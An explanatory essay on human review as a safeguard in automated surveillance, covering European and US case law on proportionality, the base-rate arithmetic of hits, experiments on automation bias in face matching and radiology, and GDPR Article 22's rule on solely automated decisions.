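# Human review as a safeguard when machines select people for surveillance

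## What human review is asked to do, and the arithmetic of hits

In automated surveillance, human review means that a person examines a machine's result before an authority passes it on or acts on it. Governments use automated systems to pick out travellers, messages, vehicles, faces and phone records for closer attention. Most of the people whose data these systems process have done nothing to arouse suspicion. When critics object that this invades the privacy of the innocent, courts, legislators and agencies often respond by requiring a human to confirm each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union, for example, made review "by non-automated means" a condition of screening airline passengers.

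Most such systems follow the same sequence. An authority, or a company whose records it can obtain, gathers data on many people. Software scans the data and produces hits, which are people, messages or records picked out for closer attention. Someone reviews the hits, and the police or another authority acts on those the reviewer confirms. A simple example is the Bavarian police's number plate readers, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) examined in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). A roadside device covertly records the plate of every passing vehicle, along with the place, time and direction of travel, and compares it with plates in police search records. If there is no match, the system deletes the entry at once. If there is a match, an officer checks the photographed plate on a screen. The officer deletes the whole entry by hand if the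 device has misread a character. If the reading is correct, the police keep the data and may pursue the car.

### List matches and pattern matches

A Bavarian hit is a list match, which means the system has found data that corresponds to an entry on a list of known persons, objects or identifiers. The reviewing officer can check the hit by comparing the plate in the photograph with the plate in the record. This comparison does not show whether the entry belongs on the list, or whether the owner of a listed car is the person the police want.

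A pattern match is a hit on someone whose data fit criteria, or a statistical model, that the authority thinks indicate risk. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 on profiling searches of this type under the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2006). A reviewer can confirm that a person has the characteristics in the profile, but the authority wants to know whether the person is dangerous, and often nothing in the file shows that.

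A pattern match is easier to check when it relates to a crime that has already happened. In the US Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building during a one-hour window. Being nearby was the only criterion, and 19 users met it. But the officers knew the time of the robbery and the direction of approach, and could compare each phone's movements with those facts. Reviewers have no such event to check against when a system picks out people who might do something later.

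### Proportionality, step by step

Privacy is a qualified right in European law, so a state may interfere with it if the interference is proportionate. Judges test this in stages. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) sets out the English version of the test, from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*. The court asks whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. German courts use nearly the same sequence, which they call legitimate purpose, suitability, necessity and proportionality "in the strict sense".

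The number plate case shows how the stages work. Averting dangers and fighting cross-border crime were legitimate purposes. Scanning was suitable because it raised the probability of finding the people and objects the police were looking for, which was all the court required. A system can meet this standard even if most of its hits are wrong. Scanning was necessary because the court saw no equally effective measure that would intrude less.

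Most of the difficulty lay in the last step, the balancing. The interference was lighter because number plates are public, the comparison takes seconds, and the system deletes non-matches before anybody learns of them. But the scanning was covert and could reach anyone, and serial checks of this kind may make people feel watched. The Bundesverfassungsgericht concluded that the interference had considerable weight. The police therefore needed objective grounds for each operation and could use the readers only to protect interests of at least considerable weight. Parts of the Bavarian law failed, among other reasons, because it did not include that limit or require the police to document their grounds, and these defects did not concern the officer at the screen.

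Human review can matter at two points in the proportionality test. A court may treat it as the less intrusive alternative to acting on raw hits, and may find that it lightens the burden on innocent people when striking the balance. How much it lightens that burden is partly a question of fact and partly one of judgment, and critics object to the test's reliance on judgment. Janjeva and colleagues cite a scholar who calls the test a discretionary exercise in judicial policymaking, and a study in which legal experts' prior policy preferences appeared to affect what they found proportionate.

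### When the interference begins

A court must decide when an interference occurs before it can weigh it. Paul Bernal, a British law lecturer quoted in Techdirt's *What's The Difference Between 'Mass Surveillance' And 'Bulk Collection'?* (2016), divides internet surveillance into three stages: gathering data, analyzing it automatically, and having humans examine the results. He says privacy advocates might hold that surveillance happens at the gathering stage. Theresa May, then the UK's Home Secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the country did not undertake mass surveillance. That is hard to reconcile with bulk collection unless surveillance starts only after the data is gathered.

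Legal systems also differ on when surveillance interferes with privacy. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in *Interference with the right to respect for private life* (2017), European courts treat the mere collection of data by intelligence services as an interference, while in the United States the interference occurs when the services access and analyse the data. *Chatrie* fits the US description, although the data had been collected by Google, whose location service over 500 million people had switched on. The US Supreme Court held that police access to even two hours of these records was a search. It did not decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable, including whether, as Chatrie argued, the warrant's first stage amounted to a "general warrant", which lets officials search without a particular target.

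Germany's Federal Administrative Court had held that number plate scanning did not interfere with anyone's rights when there was no match, or even when there was a false match, because the officer looked at the plate only to correct the machine's error. The constitutional court had also taken a more lenient view of non-matches in 2008, but it changed its position in 2018. It reasoned that the police want to check every passing car, so drivers whose plates don't match are an intended part of the operation. Each of them may drive on unhindered only if the police records contain nothing relevant about them, and the court held that this condition interferes with their rights even if nobody ever sees the plate.

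The Bundesverfassungsgericht went further in *Automated data analysis* (2023), a decision on Palantir software that police in the state of Hesse used in around 14,000 cases a year. The software linked previously separate police databases. The court ruled that analysing data the police already hold is an interference of its own, and that it can burden people more than the original collection did because it can produce new knowledge about them.

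There is a reasonable case for giving decisive weight to whether a person sees the material. One British government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that selection by machine does invade privacy, but that it mattered that this was not, in its initial stages, "apparent to human consciousness". Most people would probably rather have software skip past their letters than have an official read them. Privacy International's *Computers vs Humans* takes the opposing view that the computer's analysis already gives the agency private information, such as a person's accounts, before an official opens any message. The German reasoning seems the better guide to whether an interference exists, but the lawyer's point seems fair about how serious it is.

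Even then, courts can disagree about whether the number of people affected matters. In a case about police facial recognition, the English Court of Appeal considered the effect on an unmatched passer-by negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of passers-by. The German court did take the number into account.

### Three jobs for one reviewer

The most familiar job of human review is removing errors, as the Bavarian officer does by deleting misread plates. Review succeeds at this to the extent that the hits reviewers pass on are more often correct than the hits they receive.

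Officials also use review to make a human responsible for the decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human who acts as a "gate", without whom the process yields no decision, from one who acts as a "switch" and can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. A rule that every hit needs a signature therefore guarantees that some person was causally necessary to the outcome, but not that the person judged anything. Baum and Laux point out that people also need capacity, information and authority to do that. In token review, someone formally approves hits but has no time, information or power to reject them.

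The remaining job of human review is to limit what officials see. If software discards nearly everything and people open only the hits, officials see the private details of fewer innocent people. Murphy (2017) examines the argument that well-defined algorithmic search can limit how intrusive surveillance is, along with the problem that the state has already collected the data by then. In *Chatrie*, Google first gave the police anonymised data on 19 users, then fuller data on nine, and finally the names of three. The warrant gave the officers hardly any criteria for choosing among the users. Justice Jackson noted in her concurring opinion that they had initially asked for the fuller data and the account information on all 19, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The nine included three people whose data showed trips to and from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

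These jobs can conflict. To find out whether a pattern match is wrong, a reviewer usually has to learn more about the person, and most of the people concerned will be innocent. The Technology Advisory Panel (TAP) advises the UK's surveillance oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). Its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) treats inspection as both a safeguard and an intrusion. It tells assessors to ask whether human inspection of data is "minimal and feasible", and whether the volume or rate of results is too high for people to inspect.

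### The arithmetic

The number of errors a reviewer has to remove depends mostly on the base rate, the share of the screened population who are real targets. Suppose a system screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real targets. If it flags 90% of the targets and 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 90 true hits and about 10,000 false positives, so fewer than one hit in a hundred is correct.

Reading "99.9% accurate" as "99.9% likely to be guilty" is called the base rate fallacy, and surveillance is a standard illustration of it. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, which applies the fallacy to airline passenger data, uses the example of a city of one million people, 100 of them terrorists. A system that errs 1% of the time would correctly flag 99 terrorists and wrongly flag 9,999 other people.

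A reviewer could check the hits from the system that screens 10 million. A careful reviewer would reject 95% of the false hits, but a deferential one, affected by automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself), would reject only 70%. Both would keep 90% of the true hits.

| | True hits | False hits | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
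| After careful review | 81 | about 500 | 14% |
| After deferential review | 81 | about 3,000 | 2.6% |

Careful review spares about 9,500 people from whatever would have followed, but six out of seven people whom the careful reviewer passes on are still the wrong ones. A deferential reviewer passes on six times as many wrong people. Even if that reviewer kept all 90 true hits, fewer than 3% of the people passed on would be the right ones.

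The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the ratio of true to false. The odds after review are the odds in the population, multiplied by a factor for the machine and another for the reviewer. Each factor is the share of targets let through divided by the share of non-targets let through:

(100 ÷ 9,999,900) × (0.9 ÷ 0.001) × (0.9 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.162, or 81 to 500.

The machine's factor is 900, the careful reviewer's is 18 and the deferential reviewer's is 3. For most of the hits that pass review to be correct, the reviewer's factor would have to exceed 111, which means rejecting at least 99.2% of the false hits while keeping 90% of the true ones. An officer comparing two number plates might manage that, but someone reading a risk profile seems much less likely to.

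Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that the reviewer adds independent information. A reviewer who rejects 95% of non-targets in a general test may do far worse on the hits, because the false hits are innocent people who look like targets in the data. If the reviewer has only the data that the machine used, both will tend to be wrong about the same people, and the reviewer's factor falls towards 1. If it reaches 1, the odds stay at 90 to 10,000, however many people sign off. Baum and Laux make the related point that two humans in the same position can differ in whether they form their judgment independently of the system or through it, and that the value of a human check often depends on this difference.

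Reviewing the 10,090 hits in the example at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. According to earlier research cited by Janjeva and colleagues, intelligence analysts regard a missed threat as the most serious error and are likely to tolerate more false positives when time is short or stakes are high. They therefore have good reasons to forward a doubtful hit even when they aren't deferring to the machine.

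An outsider also cannot judge the quality of review from the confirmation rate alone, which is the share of hits that reviewers accept. The rate is about 6% for the careful reviewer and about 31% for the deferential one, but a better machine would raise it too.

### Out of the reviewer's reach

The system in the example missed ten of the 100 targets, and reviewers never see them. Review can only add to the number missed. The careful reviewer wrongly dismisses nine of the 90 true hits, so 19 targets escape in total. To find the ten that the system missed, an agency has to loosen the system's threshold, which will normally bring more false hits and more work for the same reviewers.

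Review also cannot undo the scan. By the time anyone looks at a hit, the system has already processed the data of all 10 million people, and for those it did not flag there is nothing to review. On the German view, the scan is an interference that needs its own justification, though someone who thinks that privacy suffers only when a human looks will see no harm in it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht has looked for that justification in conditions that apply before the software runs. In 2006 it required a specific danger to interests such as life, liberty or the security of the state before police could run profiling searches, and held that the general threat of terrorism since the attacks of 11 September 2001 was not enough. In 2023 it told legislators that they could control the severity of automated analysis by restricting the data that go into it and the methods the police may use.

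## Experiments on people who check machine outputs

Experiments can measure whether people behave more like the careful reviewer or the deferential one. Researchers give participants a task and a machine's answer that is sometimes wrong, then compare their results with those of people who work without the machine. This research began in aviation, where Skitka and colleagues published experiments on simulated flight monitoring in 1999. Their work is a standard reference for the finding that people often follow a system's recommendation even when it conflicts with their training or other information they have.

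Green (2022) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that automation bias can lead to two errors. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. Commission errors matter most when people review surveillance hits, because each one sends an innocent person on to the next stage.

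### Wrong advice in the clinic

Some of the largest effects come from medicine. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the readers' trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

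| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong. The correct suggestions also helped the readers, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an error rate of 12 in 40 is low for surveillance. In the earlier example of a system that screens 10 million people, more than 99% of the hits were false.

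*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, published in 2025, comes closer to the situation of someone who reviews a false hit. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that extensive experience can protect against a false alarm.

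### Matching faces

Face matching is closer to police and border work. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers in Maryland whether each of 12 difficult pairs of photographs showed one person or two. A control group saw only the photographs. The other volunteers also saw a label, "same person" or "different people". The researchers told some of them that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a human. Each pair had one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels contained no information.

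| Label | Non-matching pairs accepted as a match | Matching pairs accepted as a match | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

The labels hardly changed volunteers' average accuracy, but they did change the kind of error volunteers made. Howard and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, in which sensitivity is a person's ability to tell matches from non-matches, and the criterion is how much similarity the person requires before declaring a match. The labels had no significant effect on sensitivity but shifted the criterion. Volunteers apparently paid as much attention to the faces as before, but a "same person" label made them readier to accept a match.

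A reviewer of surveillance hits is always in the "same person" condition, because the machine sends on only what it has matched. The reviewer's factor from the previous section (true matches let through relative to false ones) was about 3.7 for the volunteers without a label and about 2.9 with a "same person" label, close to the 3 assumed for the deferential reviewer. That difference is modest. It seems more important that even the unlabelled factor is far below the 111 that the example required for most confirmed hits to be correct. The researchers deliberately picked hard pairs, but false hits from a face search are also likely to be lookalikes.

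More recent experiments use algorithms that are right most of the time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people in the United States saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. They judged whether the faces matched, saw a simulated system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. On the few pairs where the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, because people abandoned answers that had been right. The design is limited in that participants couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, whereas a reviewer at a desk usually could.

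*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a real algorithm that was about 93% accurate. In the first of its three experiments, 94 participants judged 192 pairs. They did better overall with the algorithm than without it, but when it was wrong they did worse than they had with no help. Help from a good system therefore raises average accuracy but makes people worse at catching the system's errors, which is what review is supposed to do.

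### Overruling correct answers

Participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues scored 78.9%. They would have scored 92.3% by copying the system, so they must have overruled many of its correct verdicts. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave participants the output of a system that made no errors on the test pairs. They told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar pairs, but nobody scored 100%.

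Professionals also overrule machines, sometimes with worse results. Green cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. However, an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

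The broadest evidence is a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites it in criticizing the phrase "human in the loop". The review found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on creative ones. Adding people made the results worse when the AI was better than they were, but the combination brought gains when it wasn't. This suggests that human review would work best where the reviewer is the better judge, as a police officer may be when comparing a blurred number plate with an entry in a file.

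Reviewing hits could still be useful despite these results, because most of the experiments measure overall accuracy and let people turn a "no" into a "yes". A reviewer who sees only hits, and can only confirm or drop them, can't add false positives. If that reviewer overrules a correct hit, the agency loses a real target, but the mistake doesn't place an innocent person under suspicion.

Suppose reviewers treated the 90 true hits and roughly 10,000 false ones in the earlier example as the Maryland volunteers treated pairs labelled "same person". They would drop about 7,500 innocent people and pass on about 2,500, but they would also dismiss about 25 of the real targets. Only around 2.5% of the people they passed on would be real targets. Whether such a review is worth having depends on what the authority does to the 2,500 innocent people who are passed on.

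### Why reviewers go along

The most basic mechanism is anchoring, in which people's judgments shift towards an answer they have already seen. Respect for computers doesn't fully explain this effect, because Howard and colleagues' volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces more than a computer's, yet labels from either source influenced them equally. In an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, which Kokje and colleagues describe, labels affected people even when the experimenters had told them to ignore the labels.

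Machine outputs influence people more when the task is hard. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that an algorithm influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*). In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants were most likely to abandon a correct answer if they had first given it as a guess. When the system was wrong, people changed 33% of their guesses to agree with it, but only 6.7% of the answers they had called definite.

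People also become less vigilant after seeing reliable labels. Fysh and Bindemann's participants accepted more of the wrong labels after a round in which every label was correct and they received feedback on their answers. People and algorithms also find the same faces confusing. Mueller and colleagues point to earlier work in which human accuracy rose and fell with the algorithm's similarity scores. This supports the worry that a reviewer may not add independent information.

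Experiments have given different results on whether people miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues report an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of the face pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when half were. Kokje and colleagues tried mismatch rates of 50%, 10% and 5% and found no significant difference in accuracy, although people were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. They note that Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether their answers were correct, whereas participants were not told in their own experiment or in two others that found no effect on accuracy.

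Mass screening differs from a passport desk in that the rare event is a genuine hit rather than an impostor. If the effect carries over, reviewers who learn how their cases turn out will get used to false alarms and start to dismiss real targets. Reviewers who never hear back would avoid this habit, but they may not discover how unreliable the system is and, with little except its label to go by, may keep deferring to it.

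Fear of blame adds to the pressure to agree. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hesitate to override a system because it could later turn out to have been right. In Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019, employment advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and unclear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The incentives are probably worse for someone who screens for terrorists, since a missed attacker can become a public scandal, while a needless search of an innocent traveller usually doesn't.

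Employers' goals can affect how people review machine outputs, even without explicit orders. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, is a serious real-world example. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

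The number of hits has a similar effect because it determines how long a reviewer can spend on each. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, time pressure made participants change more answers to agree with the system. The pressure didn't significantly increase how often they accepted the system's errors, but each time condition included only two errors, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The EDPS notes that people also become less vigilant over time when they monitor a system that seldom fails.

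Giving reviewers more information does not necessarily help them catch errors. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a photograph of a robber with three faces supposedly returned by a search, all of presumably innocent people. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a record of similar crimes, imprisonment at the time of the robbery, or military service. Participants most often picked the candidate with the criminal record. Reviewers of pattern matches often depend on such background information, and this experiment suggests that an incriminating but irrelevant detail can make a false match look correct.

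### What happens when designers try to fix it

Explanations are one popular way to try to make reviewers more independent, and many policies on human oversight call for them, but the results are disappointing. In an experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. Wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. Green cites studies in which explanations increased trust in wrong advice, in one case even though the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. But the EDPS also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that explanations can reduce overreliance if the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to check.

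These findings are consistent if an explanation helps only when it makes a wrong answer easier to spot. An explanation of a list match could often do this, for instance by showing which characters of a number plate the camera had read. An explanation of a pattern match could list the criteria a traveller met, but that would not show whether the traveller was dangerous.

Confidence scores have done little better. In their third experiment, with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues added a similarity percentage to the algorithm's verdict. Mean performance rose by 1.13%, with no improvement on pairs where the algorithm was wrong. Mueller and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they saw a score or only a verdict, although seeing only a verdict made them more likely to answer "match" and overconfident on difficult pairs. Telling Kokje and colleagues' participants the algorithm's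 overall accuracy didn't help either. They performed about equally well whether they believed it was right 95% or 70% of the time.

Scores can also change how faces look. In another task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly gave the three innocent candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, and participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the robber. But the scores made no difference to whom they picked. In all, 74% of participants picked someone, and their choices were split almost evenly between the three scores. Reminding people that the right answer can be "none of them" may matter more here, although participants already had that option.

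Asking reviewers to judge before they see the machine's answer is more promising. Green reports that this can improve the results of people working with algorithms, and the EDPS recommends it for tasks that aren't urgent. But participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues gave their own answers first and still switched to the system's wrong ones. In surveillance, a reviewer who receives only flagged records also knows what the machine concluded before opening the file. An agency could avoid this by mixing in records that the system had not flagged, but officials would then be reading about people who were not under even automated suspicion.

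Another common safeguard is a second reviewer, sometimes called the four-eyes principle. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential version, in which one person checks another's decision, from a parallel version, in which two people decide without seeing each other's answers. The face experiments favour the parallel version. Labels from a human swayed Howard and colleagues' volunteers as much as labels from a computer, so a reviewer who sees a colleague's decision is likely to be swayed by it too. Howard and colleagues also cite research in which pairs of people did no better than the better of the two, or did worse than would be expected if their errors were independent. Combining separate judgments statistically works better. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people and algorithms worked independently, and their combined decisions were more accurate than those of either alone.

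Airport security uses software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional dangerous items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this approach as a way to keep reviewers alert. For surveillance hits, it would be more useful to do the reverse and plant files of invented innocent people, marked as hits, to see how many the reviewers confirm. This would show an agency what share of false hits gets through, which it can't learn from the confirmation rate. Such files are easy to make for list matches but harder for pattern matches, because someone first has to decide what evidence should clear a person.

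Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. According to Green, the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. The EDPS cites research showing that exposing people to the system's failures during training helps. Ordinary job experience is a weaker protection. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which passport officers matched faces no better than untrained people, although specialist facial examiners do reliably well. Most of the experiments can fairly be criticized for using volunteers instead of officials, but the passport officers' results show that officials don't always do better.

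The layout of a screen can affect how often people make false identifications. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, built a copy of the interface that Italian police use for face searches, which always returns 50 candidates, and tested it on 180 untrained people. When the wanted person was not among the 50, participants made fewer false identifications with the layout that showed the most faces at once than when they saw four at a time or one at a time. Research on eyewitness line-ups has often found the opposite, that showing faces one at a time leads to fewer false identifications.

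A newer concern is that fluent, assured text from language models may seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. An agency that has a model summarize why someone is suspicious should therefore not assume that the effect on reviewers will be at most as large as in studies of labels and scores.

### Green's case against relying on review

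Green uses this kind of evidence to criticise policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He collected 41 of them, including laws, official guidance and documents about particular risk-assessment tools. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches fail because people can't reliably do what the policies expect.

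His more original claim is that these policies do harm. If lawmakers believe that a person will catch the errors, they worry less about whether the algorithm is good enough to use. Responsibility also moves from the leaders who bought the system to the employee who operates it. After a false face match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. Agencies can thus praise an algorithm as better than people, then defend it when it fails by saying that people were in charge.

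Green's main example of the resulting confusion is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, provided they used their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and needs its own justification if it does. He thinks officials who trust an algorithm only if people often override it should improve it or stop using it.

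Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which the default assumption would be that human review doesn't work, rather than that it does. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be banned however accurate the system was, and Green suggests police facial recognition as one. For other uses, the agency would have to show that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests and that the decision is suitable for an algorithm. The more a decision depends on individual judgment, the less suitable it is. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can. Researchers would test people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring them after adoption.

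The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green uses Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a city-level model. Departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

### Replies to Green

One reply is that the evidence supports better design more than it supports giving up on review. The EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis and sets out 12 assumptions that it considers unsafe:

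- About the technology, that systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected, and will hand over to a human in unusual cases.
- About people working with machines, that automation doesn't influence their judgment, that a supervised system isn't making automated decisions, that operators have real authority and the means to override, that humans and machines work better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a bad system.
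- About the operators themselves, that they know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

Following Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS holds that an operator needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role, such as a commitment to fair decisions. It places most of the duties on the organisation, which must provide enough time, proper training and protection from reprisals. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding by itself. Outside auditors should check how often operators agree with the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95% of cases. Like any confirmation rate, this could reflect a good system or inattentive officers.

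Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS also draws on, probably offers the best answer to Green. Like Green, he distrusts human overseers, and he designs oversight around that distrust, much as constitutions divide power because officials may abuse it. His six principles require organisations to justify the system, rotate overseers, have several people decide together, keep each body's powers narrow, let affected people go to court, and publish how oversight works, including test results. Laux says this wouldn't make AI systems free of risk, and the EDPS adds that his approach may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased.

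Green's and Laux's positions are closer than they look. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but says how much is an open empirical question, while Laux would also make organisations justify a system and publish their tests. They differ mostly over how much a well-designed review would solve. Green points out that even perfect reviewers couldn't fix an algorithm that violates rights or expands surveillance, and that their success would make it harder to argue against using it. The EDPS similarly says authorities should prohibit unlawful systems rather than try to repair them through review. This objection is strong for mass screening, where even flawless review can't undo the scan.

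Green's burden of proof is harder to apply to some forms of surveillance than to others. An agency that matches faces or number plates can test its reviewers before adoption, because it can find out which matches are true. An agency that looks for future terrorists often has no known correct answers to test its reviewers against, and in a realistic test nearly every hit would be false. It could at least include invented innocent people in a test and measure how many of them its reviewers refer for further action. Public approval is also hard to apply to secret programmes, whose operators will say that publishing the criteria would help people evade them. A city council can debate cameras in the open, but an intelligence agency would probably have to give the evidence about its reviewers to a court or an oversight body with access to classified material.

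## GDPR Article 22 and the meaning of a "solely automated" decision

Many of the policies that Green criticises restrict only "solely" automated decisions. The best-known rule of this type is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It restricts important decisions in which no human takes a real part. An important decision that a person reviews may therefore still fall under Article 22, depending on what the reviewer contributes.

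### From French law to Article 22

The idea of restricting solely automated decisions comes from France's data protection act of January 1978, which had two rules for decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person at all, while public authorities and private companies could use a profile as long as it was not their only basis. French legislators apparently thought that adding human judgment was enough of a safeguard for administrative and commercial decisions, but not for court rulings.

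The European Commission chose the weaker version when it drafted the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In its 1992 explanation of the draft, it warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This describes automation bias, years before Skitka's flight experiments. But Article 15 of the Directive covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it arguably didn't cover a decision signed by an official who had given the computer's result too much weight.

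Article 15 also applied only to processing intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as someone's creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Article 22 covers any automated processing, "including profiling". Its wording can therefore include list matches as well as pattern matches, although the GDPR's preamble still describes decisions that evaluate personal aspects.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them "similarly significantly". Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The organisation must also provide safeguards, including the right to human intervention and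 to contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about religion or health. Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

### More than a token gesture

The standard interpretation of "solely" comes from the Article 29 Working Party, in which Europe's national data protection authorities worked together until 2018. Under its guidelines on automated decisions, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without really influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

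A reviewer must be able to use their authority to change a decision in practice. The Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged or prohibited changes would probably fail this test. Reviewers must also consider all the relevant data, so they probably need more than the machine's score and the facts used to produce it.

The guidelines don't set a minimum time, but nobody can consider all the relevant data in a few seconds. If one person reviewed the 10,090 hits in the earlier example in a month of about 140 working hours, each file would get about 50 seconds. That might be enough time to compare two number plates, but not to investigate why a traveller's bookings resemble those of a smuggler.

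In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned the test into practical questions for organisations, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Like the EDPS, the authority makes the organisation responsible for the conditions in which reviewers work, rather than asking only whether an employee had permission to disagree.

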